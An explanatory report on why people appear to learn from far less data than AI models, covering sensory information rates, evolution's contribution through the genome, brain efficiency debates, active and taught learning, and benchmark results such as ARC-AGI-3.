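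The brain might learn from far more information than it uses to choose an action, which is a more serious problem for this report's question. Zheng and Meister respond by pointing to an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges in only about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible orientation, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Learning this restriction perfectly takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other general features of natural scenes take similarly few bits to learn, because they are much the same everywhere in the visual field.

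That works for simple statistics such as the angles of edges. Learning what thousands of kinds of object look like, or how water and cloth move, must take many more bits, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those bits a child absorbs without noticing. The brain could store them. Zheng and Meister calculate that its synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes, while a person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They accept that unconscious learning could bypass the limit of 10 bits per second, but say that nobody has convincingly proposed how.

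### People born blind or deaf

Patel points out that people who lack a major sense aren't much less intelligent than others, so the sheer volume of sensory data can't explain human intelligence. A child born blind receives none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes of visual data and can still grow up to be a lawyer or a mathematician. Most of that data therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence, although it is necessary for skills that depend on sight.

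Patel goes further and says, without giving a count, that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. But a deaf child whose parents sign may see about as much language as a hearing child hears, so the claim about sensory data is much more convincing than the one about language.

The argument does not settle whether people need some sensory contact with the world. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears, and a deaf child still sees. One sense can often replace another, as when touch reveals the shape of a cup that a blind child cannot see. But no person learns from text alone, whereas language models learn mostly from text. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that words are all the data that matters, or that a program could reach human intelligence from 200 million tokens of text.

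An experiment with real children's language weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small language models on transcripts from cameras worn by children in 20 families. With all the families' speech combined, a version of GPT-2, an early language model, chose the grammatical sentence in 67 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On a test of everyday knowledge about the physical and social world, it scored 50 percent, which was also chance level. The small amount of text may explain much of this failure. The transcripts contain only 2.8 million tokens, about four months of speech at the rate that Brushe and colleagues measured, and models trained on up to 200 million words of artificial dialogues improved more on such knowledge as their data grew. The model may also have learned little about the world because the transcripts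 leave out everything the children saw and touched.

A person therefore probably learns from much less data than the raw sensory total, but at least as much as the word count. Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens would imply a gap of about 2 to 4 orders of magnitude, while the estimates based on words and on information used would imply a gap of 4 or more.

### Single skills

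Patel also compares how much experience people and self-driving cars need to learn to drive. A teenager can learn in about 20 hours, but already knows how objects move, so Patel adds all 16 years of earlier experience. By his estimate, this total is still 3 to 4 orders of magnitude less than the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, which implies that the companies needed roughly 10^8 to 10^9 hours. Patel gives no source for their totals, and a company with a large fleet may collect far more data than it needs.

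He says a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. But the AI systems have to learn both the task and the controls, while the person already knows how to do the task, so the comparison isn't quite of the same skill.

His example from programming is more useful because the person and the model both already know a lot. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while AI developers pay at least hundreds of human experts per skill to write examples and grading rules. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. However, the model generates these attempts itself, so they mainly use computation rather than human data.

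People can also learn a new game quickly, and Frank gives the example of a child learning the rules of a board game at school. Large language models can do something similar through in-context learning, performing a new task after reading instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. So a trained model can sometimes learn a new task from as few examples as a person. But people retain what they learn, while a model usually needs further training to keep the skill once the prompt is gone.

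### Different end points

Language models also learn far more than any one person knows, which accounts for part of their extra data. Wilcox and colleagues note that the training text of large models usually covers dozens of languages, and that 17 percent of Llama 3's was computer code. Removing the code would shrink the data by a factor of only 1.2. If the text were divided equally among 50 languages, keeping one would shrink it by a factor of 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Most of the gap between models and people, which is 4.5 orders of magnitude or more, would remain. It is harder to estimate how much text a model needs to learn the obscure facts that no single person knows. People also learn things that a model trained on text never does, such as how to walk and cook.

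A fairer comparison would measure how much data people and models each need to acquire the same ability. For grammar, the gap nearly disappears. The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words. Its organisers chose that limit because children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Wilcox and colleagues report that the best models came within a few percentage points of people at judging whether sentences are grammatical. However, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that a model trained on ten passes through 100 million words gets more data, and better structured data, than a child who hears everything once.

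In-context learning needs much more text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 million words were too few for it to emerge reliably. The paper cites earlier work in which the parts of a network responsible for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the contest's limit. Learning new tasks as flexibly as a child does takes even more. GPT-3, one of the first models to handle a wide variety of new tasks this way, trained on about 500 billion tokens by Frank's count. That is between 900 and 12,500 times the amount of language a 20-year-old has encountered.

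Frank raises a related concern that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help but give models hard ones. He also notes, however, that adults pass most of the tests written for language models despite having learned from far less language.

Replacing Llama 3 with GPT-3 as the end point cuts the data thirtyfold, and replacing a model trained on 100 trillion tokens cuts it 200-fold. By this rough estimate, the models' extra knowledge and ability account for about 1.5 to 2.3 orders of magnitude of the gap in words, leaving 3 to 4. The remainder could be smaller, because GPT-3 used 2020 methods and newer ones may need less text to reach its level. It could also be larger, because GPT-3 reasoned much worse than an educated adult.

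## What evolution supplied, and whether the brain is near the best possible design

Natural selection shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. It may be unfair to compare one human lifetime with a model's entire training. On this view, evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, and a human life is only the short final stage. The gap in data between people and models would be a poor measure of how efficiently people learn, because most of the learning would have happened before birth.

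In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Zador develops this view in detail. He describes learning as a process nested within evolution. Evolution adjusts the genome over generations, guided by how many offspring each animal leaves, and learning adjusts the synapses within a lifetime. For an artificial network, training has to do what both processes do for an animal. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples.

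### How much computation evolution performed

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation in this earlier stage (TAI is transformative AI). Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumed that all the animals alive at a typical moment performed 10^25 FLOP per second between them. That gives a total of 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^17 times the lifetime figure. (Astral Codex Ten gives the evolution figure as 10^45, but Cotra's own text has 10^41.)

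Most of this computation took place in animals about as simple as worms. Cotra's typical animal is a nematode, a tiny roundworm. She estimates that it performs 10^4 FLOP per second and assumes that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Today's 7 billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform nearly as much computation as the nematodes, but people did not exist for almost all of evolutionary history.

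The estimate leaves out cells that existed before neurons, the chemistry of DNA, and the animals' surroundings. In the smallest animals, simulating the DNA chemistry might take more computation than simulating the neurons. A discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* considers how much computation simulating an environment would add. One participant thought very long training on fairly simple games might be enough, without a detailed physical world.

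Evolution is a wasteful way to search for good designs. Cotra expected that people could improve on it with smaller populations and less noisy measures of success. She gave about a 10 percent chance that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take more computation than evolution did.

Counting evolution's full 10^41 FLOP toward every brain's training compute makes sense only if a newborn inherits the results of all that computation, and a genome can't carry much information. If the full amount did count, AI would already be the more efficient learner, since no AI developer has used anywhere near that much computation. The brain would then no longer be evidence that AI could learn more efficiently than it does now.

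### What fits in a genome

Patel makes this reply in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he says that the most capable models take up terabytes, while the human genome is 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins. Even 3 gigabytes is too high. The genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome contains at most about one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

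The mismatch is larger than this because a list of connections must record where each one goes. Zador calculates that identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. Listing 10^14 connections therefore takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. By contrast, the genome of the simple worm *C. elegans* has ample room to specify all of its roughly 7,000 synapses.

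A person therefore can't inherit a full set of trained weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, as a copy of a model does. But a person can still inherit much that is useful, because the brain's wiring is far from arbitrary. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive list of a mouse brain's connections would take up about 10 terabytes, but notes that most of the arrangements such a list could describe would never occur. As cells divide and grow, they build the wiring from a much shorter description.

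Short rules can specify very large networks. One of Zador's examples is a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which produces a grid of any size. Another is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible given the rules of the game, a short instruction that takes enormous computation to carry out. Similarly, a genome could specify a learning rule, a wiring plan, some expectations about faces and objects, and a set of innate rewards, and leave the brain to learn the rest from experience.

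The genome's capacity may also be comparable to the amount a person learns. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, a person uses about 3.8 × 10^9 bits by age 18, fewer than the genome's 6 × 10^9 bits. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and a child may absorb more than 10 bits per second. But the genome's capacity alone doesn't show that evolution's contribution was minor.

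The size of the genome doesn't show how hard it was to find, either. A 100-bit password is short, but guessing it could take 2^100 attempts. Cotra estimated how much computation machine learning would need to find a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Her figure of about 3 × 10^33 FLOP corresponds to roughly 2 billion trials, each with about five years of simulated experience, and is 8 orders of magnitude lower than her figure for evolution. The estimate is speculative, because she doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model or that gradient descent would search the possibilities well. But it shows how much the computation required could depend on the search method.

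### Innate behaviour and artificial genomes

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without practice. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents. In other cases, animals inherit a framework that experience fills in. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they must learn to recognise individuals.

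Zador acknowledges that humans have an unusually long childhood. His evidence is strongest for movement and perception, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve. It is much weaker for algebra and programming, which are too recent for natural selection to have prepared us for them specifically, so anything evolution contributed to learning them must be general. Patel uses how recent these skills are to answer the pretraining objection. He argues that even if pretraining only makes up for evolution, that doesn't explain why a pretrained model still needs so many more examples of a new skill than an educated person does.

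*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much ability a small artificial genome can encode. The genome was a network that took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and calculated the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the larger network briefly on a task, then trained the genome to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the genome's output as the larger network's new starting weights and repeated the cycle. Finally, they tested the larger network on the task without further training.

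| Task | Compression | Score straight from the genome | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | about twice the untrained score |

The highest compression would have to be about 170 times greater to fit a list of the brain's connections into the genome. It also came from a game in which training only doubled the score, so the genome had fairly little to encode. Some of the compression was probably easy because the networks were larger than necessary. Shuvaev and colleagues note that researchers can often remove 90 percent of a network's weights with minimal loss of accuracy. They also argue that their method could describe very large networks, since the minimum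 size of the genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. That calculation doesn't show how well such networks would perform.

The genome gave the photograph network a better start but didn't make it learn faster, which is the most important result for learning efficiency. From 76 percent onwards, the network improved at the same rate as one that had reached 76 percent through ordinary training.

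The genome's effect on learning a different task varied. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning to recognize pictures of clothing. A genome for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but copying all the weights did equally well. The genome outperformed copying when the researchers transferred only the first layer of the network. It also did better when a simulated cheetah had to adapt to 50 percent stronger gravity, although the compression there was only 4.9-fold.

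So a compact genome can pass on useful features, but these experiments didn't produce a generally better learner. The researchers selected for initial performance, not learning speed. They also let the genome copy what the larger network had learned, which biological evolution can't do.

Other experiments produced similar savings on small problems. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used a small network to generate the connections between modules of 20 to 80 neurons. The modules had to remember up to 40 recent bits. The number of trained parameters stayed nearly constant as the tasks became harder, whereas direct training needed more parameters for each added bit. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connection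 between cell types, without specifying individual connections. This was enough to produce networks with some innate control of movement.

### Innate rewards

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, suspects that evolution's most important contribution was a set of loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces. Language models mostly use one simple loss function, the error in predicting the next token. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone told Patel that the brain may have many, which apply to different regions and switch on at different ages. Together they would form a curriculum, and describing it would take far less information than listing weights.

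These innate signals would have to apply to things that were absent during human evolution. Marblestone favours an explanation from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part with fixed reactions and a part that learns. The fixed part might trigger a flinch whenever something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. The learning part predicts the flinch from everything else the brain knows. The word "spider" helps predict the flinch, so a person can become alarmed when told there is a spider on their back, even though the genome contains nothing about the word.

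Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and says nobody knows what the cortex learns to predict or which learning rule it uses. But if he is right, people could give AI much of the brain's efficiency through better loss functions, without repeating evolution. Unlike the head start in the genome experiments, better loss functions could also speed up the learning of new skills.

### Cannell and Yudkowsky on the brain's design

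A learning system better than the brain may be possible, but Jacob Cannell, who has studied AI as an engineer, thinks a dramatically better one is unlikely. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that evolution explored brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly found similar solutions in distant lineages, and that human researchers, searching faster, also arrived at neural networks. He does not claim that the brain is perfect. He is mainly arguing against the idea that an AI could improve its own software by many orders of magnitude within days or weeks.

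Cannell was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, who wrote that the brain's software is less than 1 percent as efficient as the theoretical maximum. That would leave room for a more than 100-fold improvement. The figure is Yudkowsky's judgement, not a measurement. He argues that general intelligence evolved recently and that biology tends to be inefficient at complicated things it has only recently started doing. He also thinks a machine could need fewer total operations because it can perform a billion steps in sequence each second, compared with about 100 for the brain.

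Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that human ancestry suggests further gains in intelligence were not becoming dramatically harder for evolution to find. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Since then, humans have made great technological progress but have never been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve their low-level learning algorithms.

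Cannell's argument from similar solutions is weaker than it looks, because neural networks can differ greatly in efficiency. For example, Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold efficiency gain came from replacing one neural network with another. Evolution was also limited to designs that living cells can build and that small genetic changes can reach. It selected for survival and reproduction, and the brain had to run on about 20 watts.

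But Cannell has a good reply to the argument about speed. A chip that performs one instruction at a time leaves most of its circuits idle, and the most capable AI systems perform huge numbers of operations in parallel. Fast sequential processing may still help with some kinds of learning, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much.

People also differ greatly in ability, which suggests that a typical brain is not at the limit. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, another Cannell article, cited the mathematician John von Neumann as someone who used about as much energy as other people but was far more productive. The commenter also argued that humans developed civilisation as soon as they were intelligent enough, so they may be close to the minimum intelligence required. Cannell replied that he calls the brain near-optimal only by particular measures.

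Von Neumann's achievements are evidence that a brain can learn more efficiently than the average person's, but they don't show how much more efficiently. A person who learns slightly faster can accumulate more knowledge and solve problems that others never solve, so a small difference in learning efficiency may produce a large difference in achievements.

### Energy efficiency and learning efficiency

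Much of the dispute is about energy efficiency, which is a separate question from learning efficiency. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell distinguishes efficiency in energy, space, speed, circuits, data and software, and says the article does not directly address software. He estimates that the brain is within about 1 order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is a factor of about half a million from the thermodynamic limit.

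They disagree mainly about how much energy the brain's operations require. Cannell treats the signal at a synapse as a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision, which he thinks needs about 100,000 charge carriers to overcome noise. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects his analysis. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist also expects neurons to be very far from the thermodynamic limit, because they use complicated machinery to send a single bit.

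Neither answer would show whether the brain learns efficiently, because a brain could use almost no more energy than physics requires and still have a poor learning algorithm, or waste most of its energy and still have an excellent one. Even if the brain were the best learner possible on 20 watts, an AI system with many megawatts could use methods that need more power than the brain has.

The two sides also disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky points out that it surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game in about a day. Cannell replies that it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than a human could in a lifetime, so it learned quickly but was no more data-efficient than people. This is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't show that a program more data-efficient than people is impossible.

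### The comparison with evolution included

The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, no matter how long evolution took to produce it. A 750-megabyte genome, together with the cell that reads it, can produce a brain that reaches adult ability using one lifetime of computation.

Evolution's contribution affects how much effort it would likely take to find such a learner. That effort is more like research than a training run, because developers need to find a good design only once and can then reuse it. They also don't have to start from nothing. As Cannell points out, AI systems learn from human thoughts, so some of what evolution produced reaches them through text. GPT-3 was trained with about 10^23 FLOP, 18 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for evolution, and could already learn in context. It was far less capable than a person, but learning of this kind clearly didn't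 require repeating evolution.

Some of the gap may still reflect knowledge that people inherit and models must learn. Cotra suggests that a model might need a fixed amount of extra training to catch up with a baby's innate expectations about faces, objects and language. This could account for part of the difference when a model learns from scratch, but much less of it when a trained model learns something new. So the most informative comparisons are between people and trained models learning skills that evolution could not have anticipated, such as a new programming language. People do better in these comparisons, but nobody has measured the difference as carefully as the number of words a child hears.

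## How active, embodied and taught learning reduce the data a person needs

A language model usually learns from text that people collected, in an order that doesn't depend on what it already knows. A child chooses some of its own examples by looking around, grabbing things and asking questions, and adults choose others for it. People may need less data partly because they get better examples, even if they would learn no more than a model from the same example. If so, developers could close some of the gap by giving machines better examples, without finding out how the brain learns.

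### One boundary, three learners

A learner has to find a hidden boundary on a line from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Points to the left of the boundary are labeled "no" and points to the right are labeled "yes". *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses this kind of problem to compare three ways of learning.

A passive learner receives random points with their labels. It knows only that the boundary is between the rightmost "no" and the leftmost "yes". With n points, neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 points to locate the boundary to within about 0.001.

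An active learner chooses which points to ask about, starting with 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the boundary is further left, and the learner asks about 0.25 next. Every answer halves the interval that could contain the boundary, so after ten answers the interval is 1/1,024 wide. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, so the learner couldn't do much better by asking cleverer questions.

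A taught learner gets its examples from someone who already knows the answer. If the boundary is at 0.4, a teacher needs only two examples to show that it lies between 0.3996, labeled "no", and 0.4004, labeled "yes".

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) calls this last number the teaching dimension and defines it for a class of concepts, such as all possible boundaries. Each concept has a smallest set of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. The examples must work for any learner that chooses a concept consistent with them. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree in advance on a code in which the position of a single example encodes the answer.

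All three learners follow the same rule: they keep every boundary that fits the labels and discard the rest. The 500-fold difference between 1,000 examples and two comes entirely from the choice of data. But these counts don't include all the work. The teacher had to find the boundary before choosing the examples, and an active learner that can't make up its own points still has to collect about 1,000 unlabelled ones to find the ten it needs labelled.

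### Concepts that are hard to search for or teach

Choosing questions doesn't always help this much. Even within a single class of concepts, the benefit of active learning can range from enormous to almost nothing. Suppose the answer is "yes" only inside a band covering a thousandth of a line, and "no" everywhere else. A "no" rules out little more than the spot the learner asked about. With 1,000 possible positions for the band, the learner needs about 500 questions for an even chance of finding it. Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no strategy avoids this problem. If the band covers a tenth of the line instead, about ten random tries should hit it, and about 20 more questions will locate its two edges.

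A teacher can reveal the narrow band with one "yes" example. But if there might be no band at all, showing that there is none takes 1,000 examples, one for each position. Goldman and Kearns use a class like this to show that a very simple concept can be as hard to teach as the definition allows. They also prove that finding the smallest set of teaching examples is equivalent to minimum set cover, an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, found a class of fairly short logical formulas whose teaching dimension is exponential, which means that some of them take exponentially many examples to teach.

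Wrong answers reduce the advantage as well. If each answer is wrong with probability p, *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the expected number of questions needed to find one of n positions reliably as about log2(n) / (1 − H(p)). Here H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), which measures in bits how much of each answer the errors destroy. For random points, Castro, Kalish and colleagues, in *Human Active Learning*, give a minimum for the average error that any method can guarantee:

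error ≥ 1/4 × ((1 + 2p)/(1 − 2p))^(2p) × 1/(n + 1)

Setting n to 1,000 in the formula for questions, and the error to 0.001 in the formula for random points, gives these numbers:

| Wrong answers | Chosen questions, about | Random points, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 250 |
| 10% | 19 | 270 |
| 20% | 36 | 350 |
| 40% | 343 | 1,450 |

(The minimum of 250 is below the earlier figure of 1,000 because it is for the average error, and a guess in the middle of a gap usually misses the boundary by less than the gap's width.) The two formulas define success slightly differently, but wrong answers clearly increase the active learner's needs by a larger factor. With 40 percent of answers wrong, the active learner needs 34 times as many questions as before, while the minimum for the passive learner rises only sixfold. Active learning still needs less data, as it does in *Upper and Lower Error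 Bounds for Active Learning*, where answers close to the boundary become as unreliable as coin flips.

### How well people choose and teach

Castro and colleagues gave the boundary problem to 33 students. The points on the line were pictures of alien eggs, ranging from spiky to smooth, and each egg hatched into a snake or a bird. The students had to find the shape at which the usual outcome changed from one animal to the other. Some saw random eggs and others chose which egg to hatch next. Each student saw 45 eggs at each of five noise levels.

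When few outcomes were misleading, the students who chose their own eggs made better guesses than those who saw random ones. When 40 percent were misleading, choosing gave no visible advantage. Even with no misleading outcomes, the choosers' error halved only about every 22 eggs, whereas perfect choices would halve it with every egg. Eyesight probably explains part of this gap, because the students could barely distinguish shapes 0.06 apart, so even perfect choices would have stopped helping after about four eggs.

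The students who saw random eggs also learned more slowly than is theoretically possible. At two of the noise levels, their guesses didn't clearly improve as they saw more eggs. On this artificial task, people fell well short of the ideal both at choosing data and at learning from it.

People don't teach the way the theory recommends either. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand, using as few examples as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing. The participants had sorted photographs of objects along a line from least to most graspable, so in theory they needed only two examples, one on each side of the boundary. They used about eight on average, and nobody started near the boundary. Twenty began with the object they considered most graspable.

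These teachers may have been right, because a learner doesn't know in advance that graspability is what matters. Two objects near the boundary might also differ in colour, and the learner could latch on to that instead. Khan and colleagues calculate the expected error after one "yes" example at position a and one "no" example at position b, with the boundary at the midpoint:

error = ((1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

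Here c is the total difference between the two examples in irrelevant features. If c is 0, a learner has almost no error after seeing two examples right at the boundary, and 25 percent error after seeing two from the ends of the line. If c is 1/3, the average for one irrelevant feature, the boundary pair leaves 50 percent error, which is no better than guessing, and the pair from the ends leaves 31 percent. So two boundary examples are enough only for a learner that already knows which feature matters, as people often do from earlier experience.

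Children also learn from the fact that someone is teaching them. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. Children who saw an adult deliberately demonstrate one function played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of the other functions than children who saw the same function triggered seemingly by accident. The children who were taught apparently reasoned that a teacher who knew of other functions would have shown those too.

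This reasoning saves data when the teacher is thorough. For example, a learner that trusts its teacher to mark two opposite corners of a rectangle can learn the rectangle from those two points, even though many larger rectangles also contain them. Part of the saving comes from the learning rule, because a learner that ignored the teacher's intentions would need more examples. The same trust made the children miss things nobody had shown them.

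### Movement and surprise

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals learn more from what they see when they control their own movement. They raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, which the kittens spent in pairs on a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same moving scene. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, an apparatus with a shallow side and an apparent drop. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

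Both kittens received about the same amount of visual data, so the amount of data can't explain the difference, and movement may not either. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that other researchers found the result hard to replicate, and that one team suspected the passive kittens paid less attention. This team took kittens that couldn't walk around and gave them something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing on a track, or let them operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens learned to distinguish depth, while others with similar exposure to light but less to hold their attention did not.

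A follow-up by Held's group is harder to explain by attention. Each kitten saw with one eye while it moved by itself and with the other while it was carried. It later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. Attention could still be the cause if it dropped whenever the kitten was carried. The passive kittens may even have seen depth normally but not learned to act on it, an interpretation that *Where Is the Action in Perception* considers equally conceivable.

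Movement also changes what human infants see. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* explains that a crawling baby's head and eyes consistently point straight ahead, so the scene always flows past in the same way as it moves forward. A carried baby may face in any direction, and often looks at nothing in particular. The crawling baby therefore gets data that links each change in its view to a movement it has just made, information that a recording of the same scene would lack.

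Infants seek out informative data even before they can ask questions. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015), 11-month-olds saw events such as a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall. Infants then learned that the ball made a certain sound, but they didn't learn this when the wall had stopped the ball. They also tested objects in ways that suited the surprise, tending to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and drop one that had seemed to float. The study shows that surprise directs learning, but it didn't measure how many examples a child saves this way over several years.

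### Models trained on a child's recordings

If much of a child's efficiency comes from its data, a machine should learn well from the same data. Vong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* by training a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. The network learned to match video frames with some 37,500 transcribed utterances. Given the name of an object and four frames, it picked the frame showing that object 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67 percent.

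The network scored only 35 percent on new pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, much worse than before. Still, it learned the meanings of many words from a tiny amount of data, although it could not move or ask questions. Like the students who saw eggs that somebody else had picked, it benefited from other people's choices. The child decided where to look, and the parents often named what the child was looking at. Nobody trained a comparable network on video from a randomly aimed camera, so the value of those choices is unknown.

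Later work has tried to produce such data deliberately. In *BabyVLM* (2025), Wang and colleagues rewrote existing image captions to resemble the way adults speak to young children. On tests designed for infant-like models, networks trained on this material outperformed those trained on the child's recordings alone or on a similar amount of ordinary captioned images. This suggests that developers can create better training data than a child's actual experience provides, at least for simple tests.

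Simulated teachers have produced a larger saving. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small language model wrote stories and a larger one graded them for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this practice improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary next-word training, a saving of 2.6 orders of magnitude. The saving applied to the skill that the teacher rewarded. The one million words also do not include the text the teacher had learned from, which was far more than any child hears.

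### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, directly compares how efficiently people and AI systems explore. It consists of visual games on a 64 × 64 grid, with no instructions and no stated goal, so a player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. There are 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 games that only the organisers run, and 55 more for a competition (*Schema*, 2026).

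To score each level, the organisers divide the number of actions that a typical successful first-time human player needed by the number the AI used, then square the result. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, so the AI scores 1 percent. An AI scores zero on any level it doesn't finish. A total of 25 percent could therefore mean that an AI finished every level with twice as many actions as people, or that it finished only a few levels.

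*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the games that only the organisers run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels.

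Much of the improvement came from memory. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can keep between moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which kept only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The same two changes tripled an earlier model's score (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The higher score seems the fairer comparison with human players, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for it.

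A large part of the earlier human advantage may also have come from eyesight. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, completed every level of these text versions, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model.

Building a model of the game can replace real actions. Zeng and colleagues had AI systems write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The systems scored about 99 percent on the public games, but the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger AI model and kept the better result, so the score leaves out the actions in discarded attempts. Astra also worked out compact rules for the games, and thinking longer saved both actions and money. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6 percent for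 $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7 percent for $26,098 at maximum effort.

People no longer have a clear advantage in how much new experience they need for short games that depend on basic knowledge of objects and space. Astra reached this level after training on far more data than any person sees, and its developers could have practised on the public games, whereas the human players were seeing theirs for the first time. The result shows that an artificial system can explore a new environment as efficiently as a person, but it doesn't cover slower skills such as controlling a robot arm.

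### What the counts of examples leave out

Selecting data can reduce the number of examples a model trains on, but the selection itself takes compute. Suppose a model reads 1,000 equally long examples and trains only on the ten most useful. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model uses 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads and 6 for each token it trains on. Training on all 1,000 examples would then take 6,000 units of compute, while reading them all and training on ten would take 2,060. Selection therefore cuts the number of training examples 100-fold but the compute only about threefold. A smaller model could select the examples with less compute, though it might choose worse ones.

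Exploration outside a computer has other drawbacks. A robot performs its experiments in real time and can break things, and a doctor can't try arbitrary doses on patients to find a boundary in ten steps. Teaching takes the time of someone who knows the answer. Patel points out that AI developers already pay for a lot of teaching.

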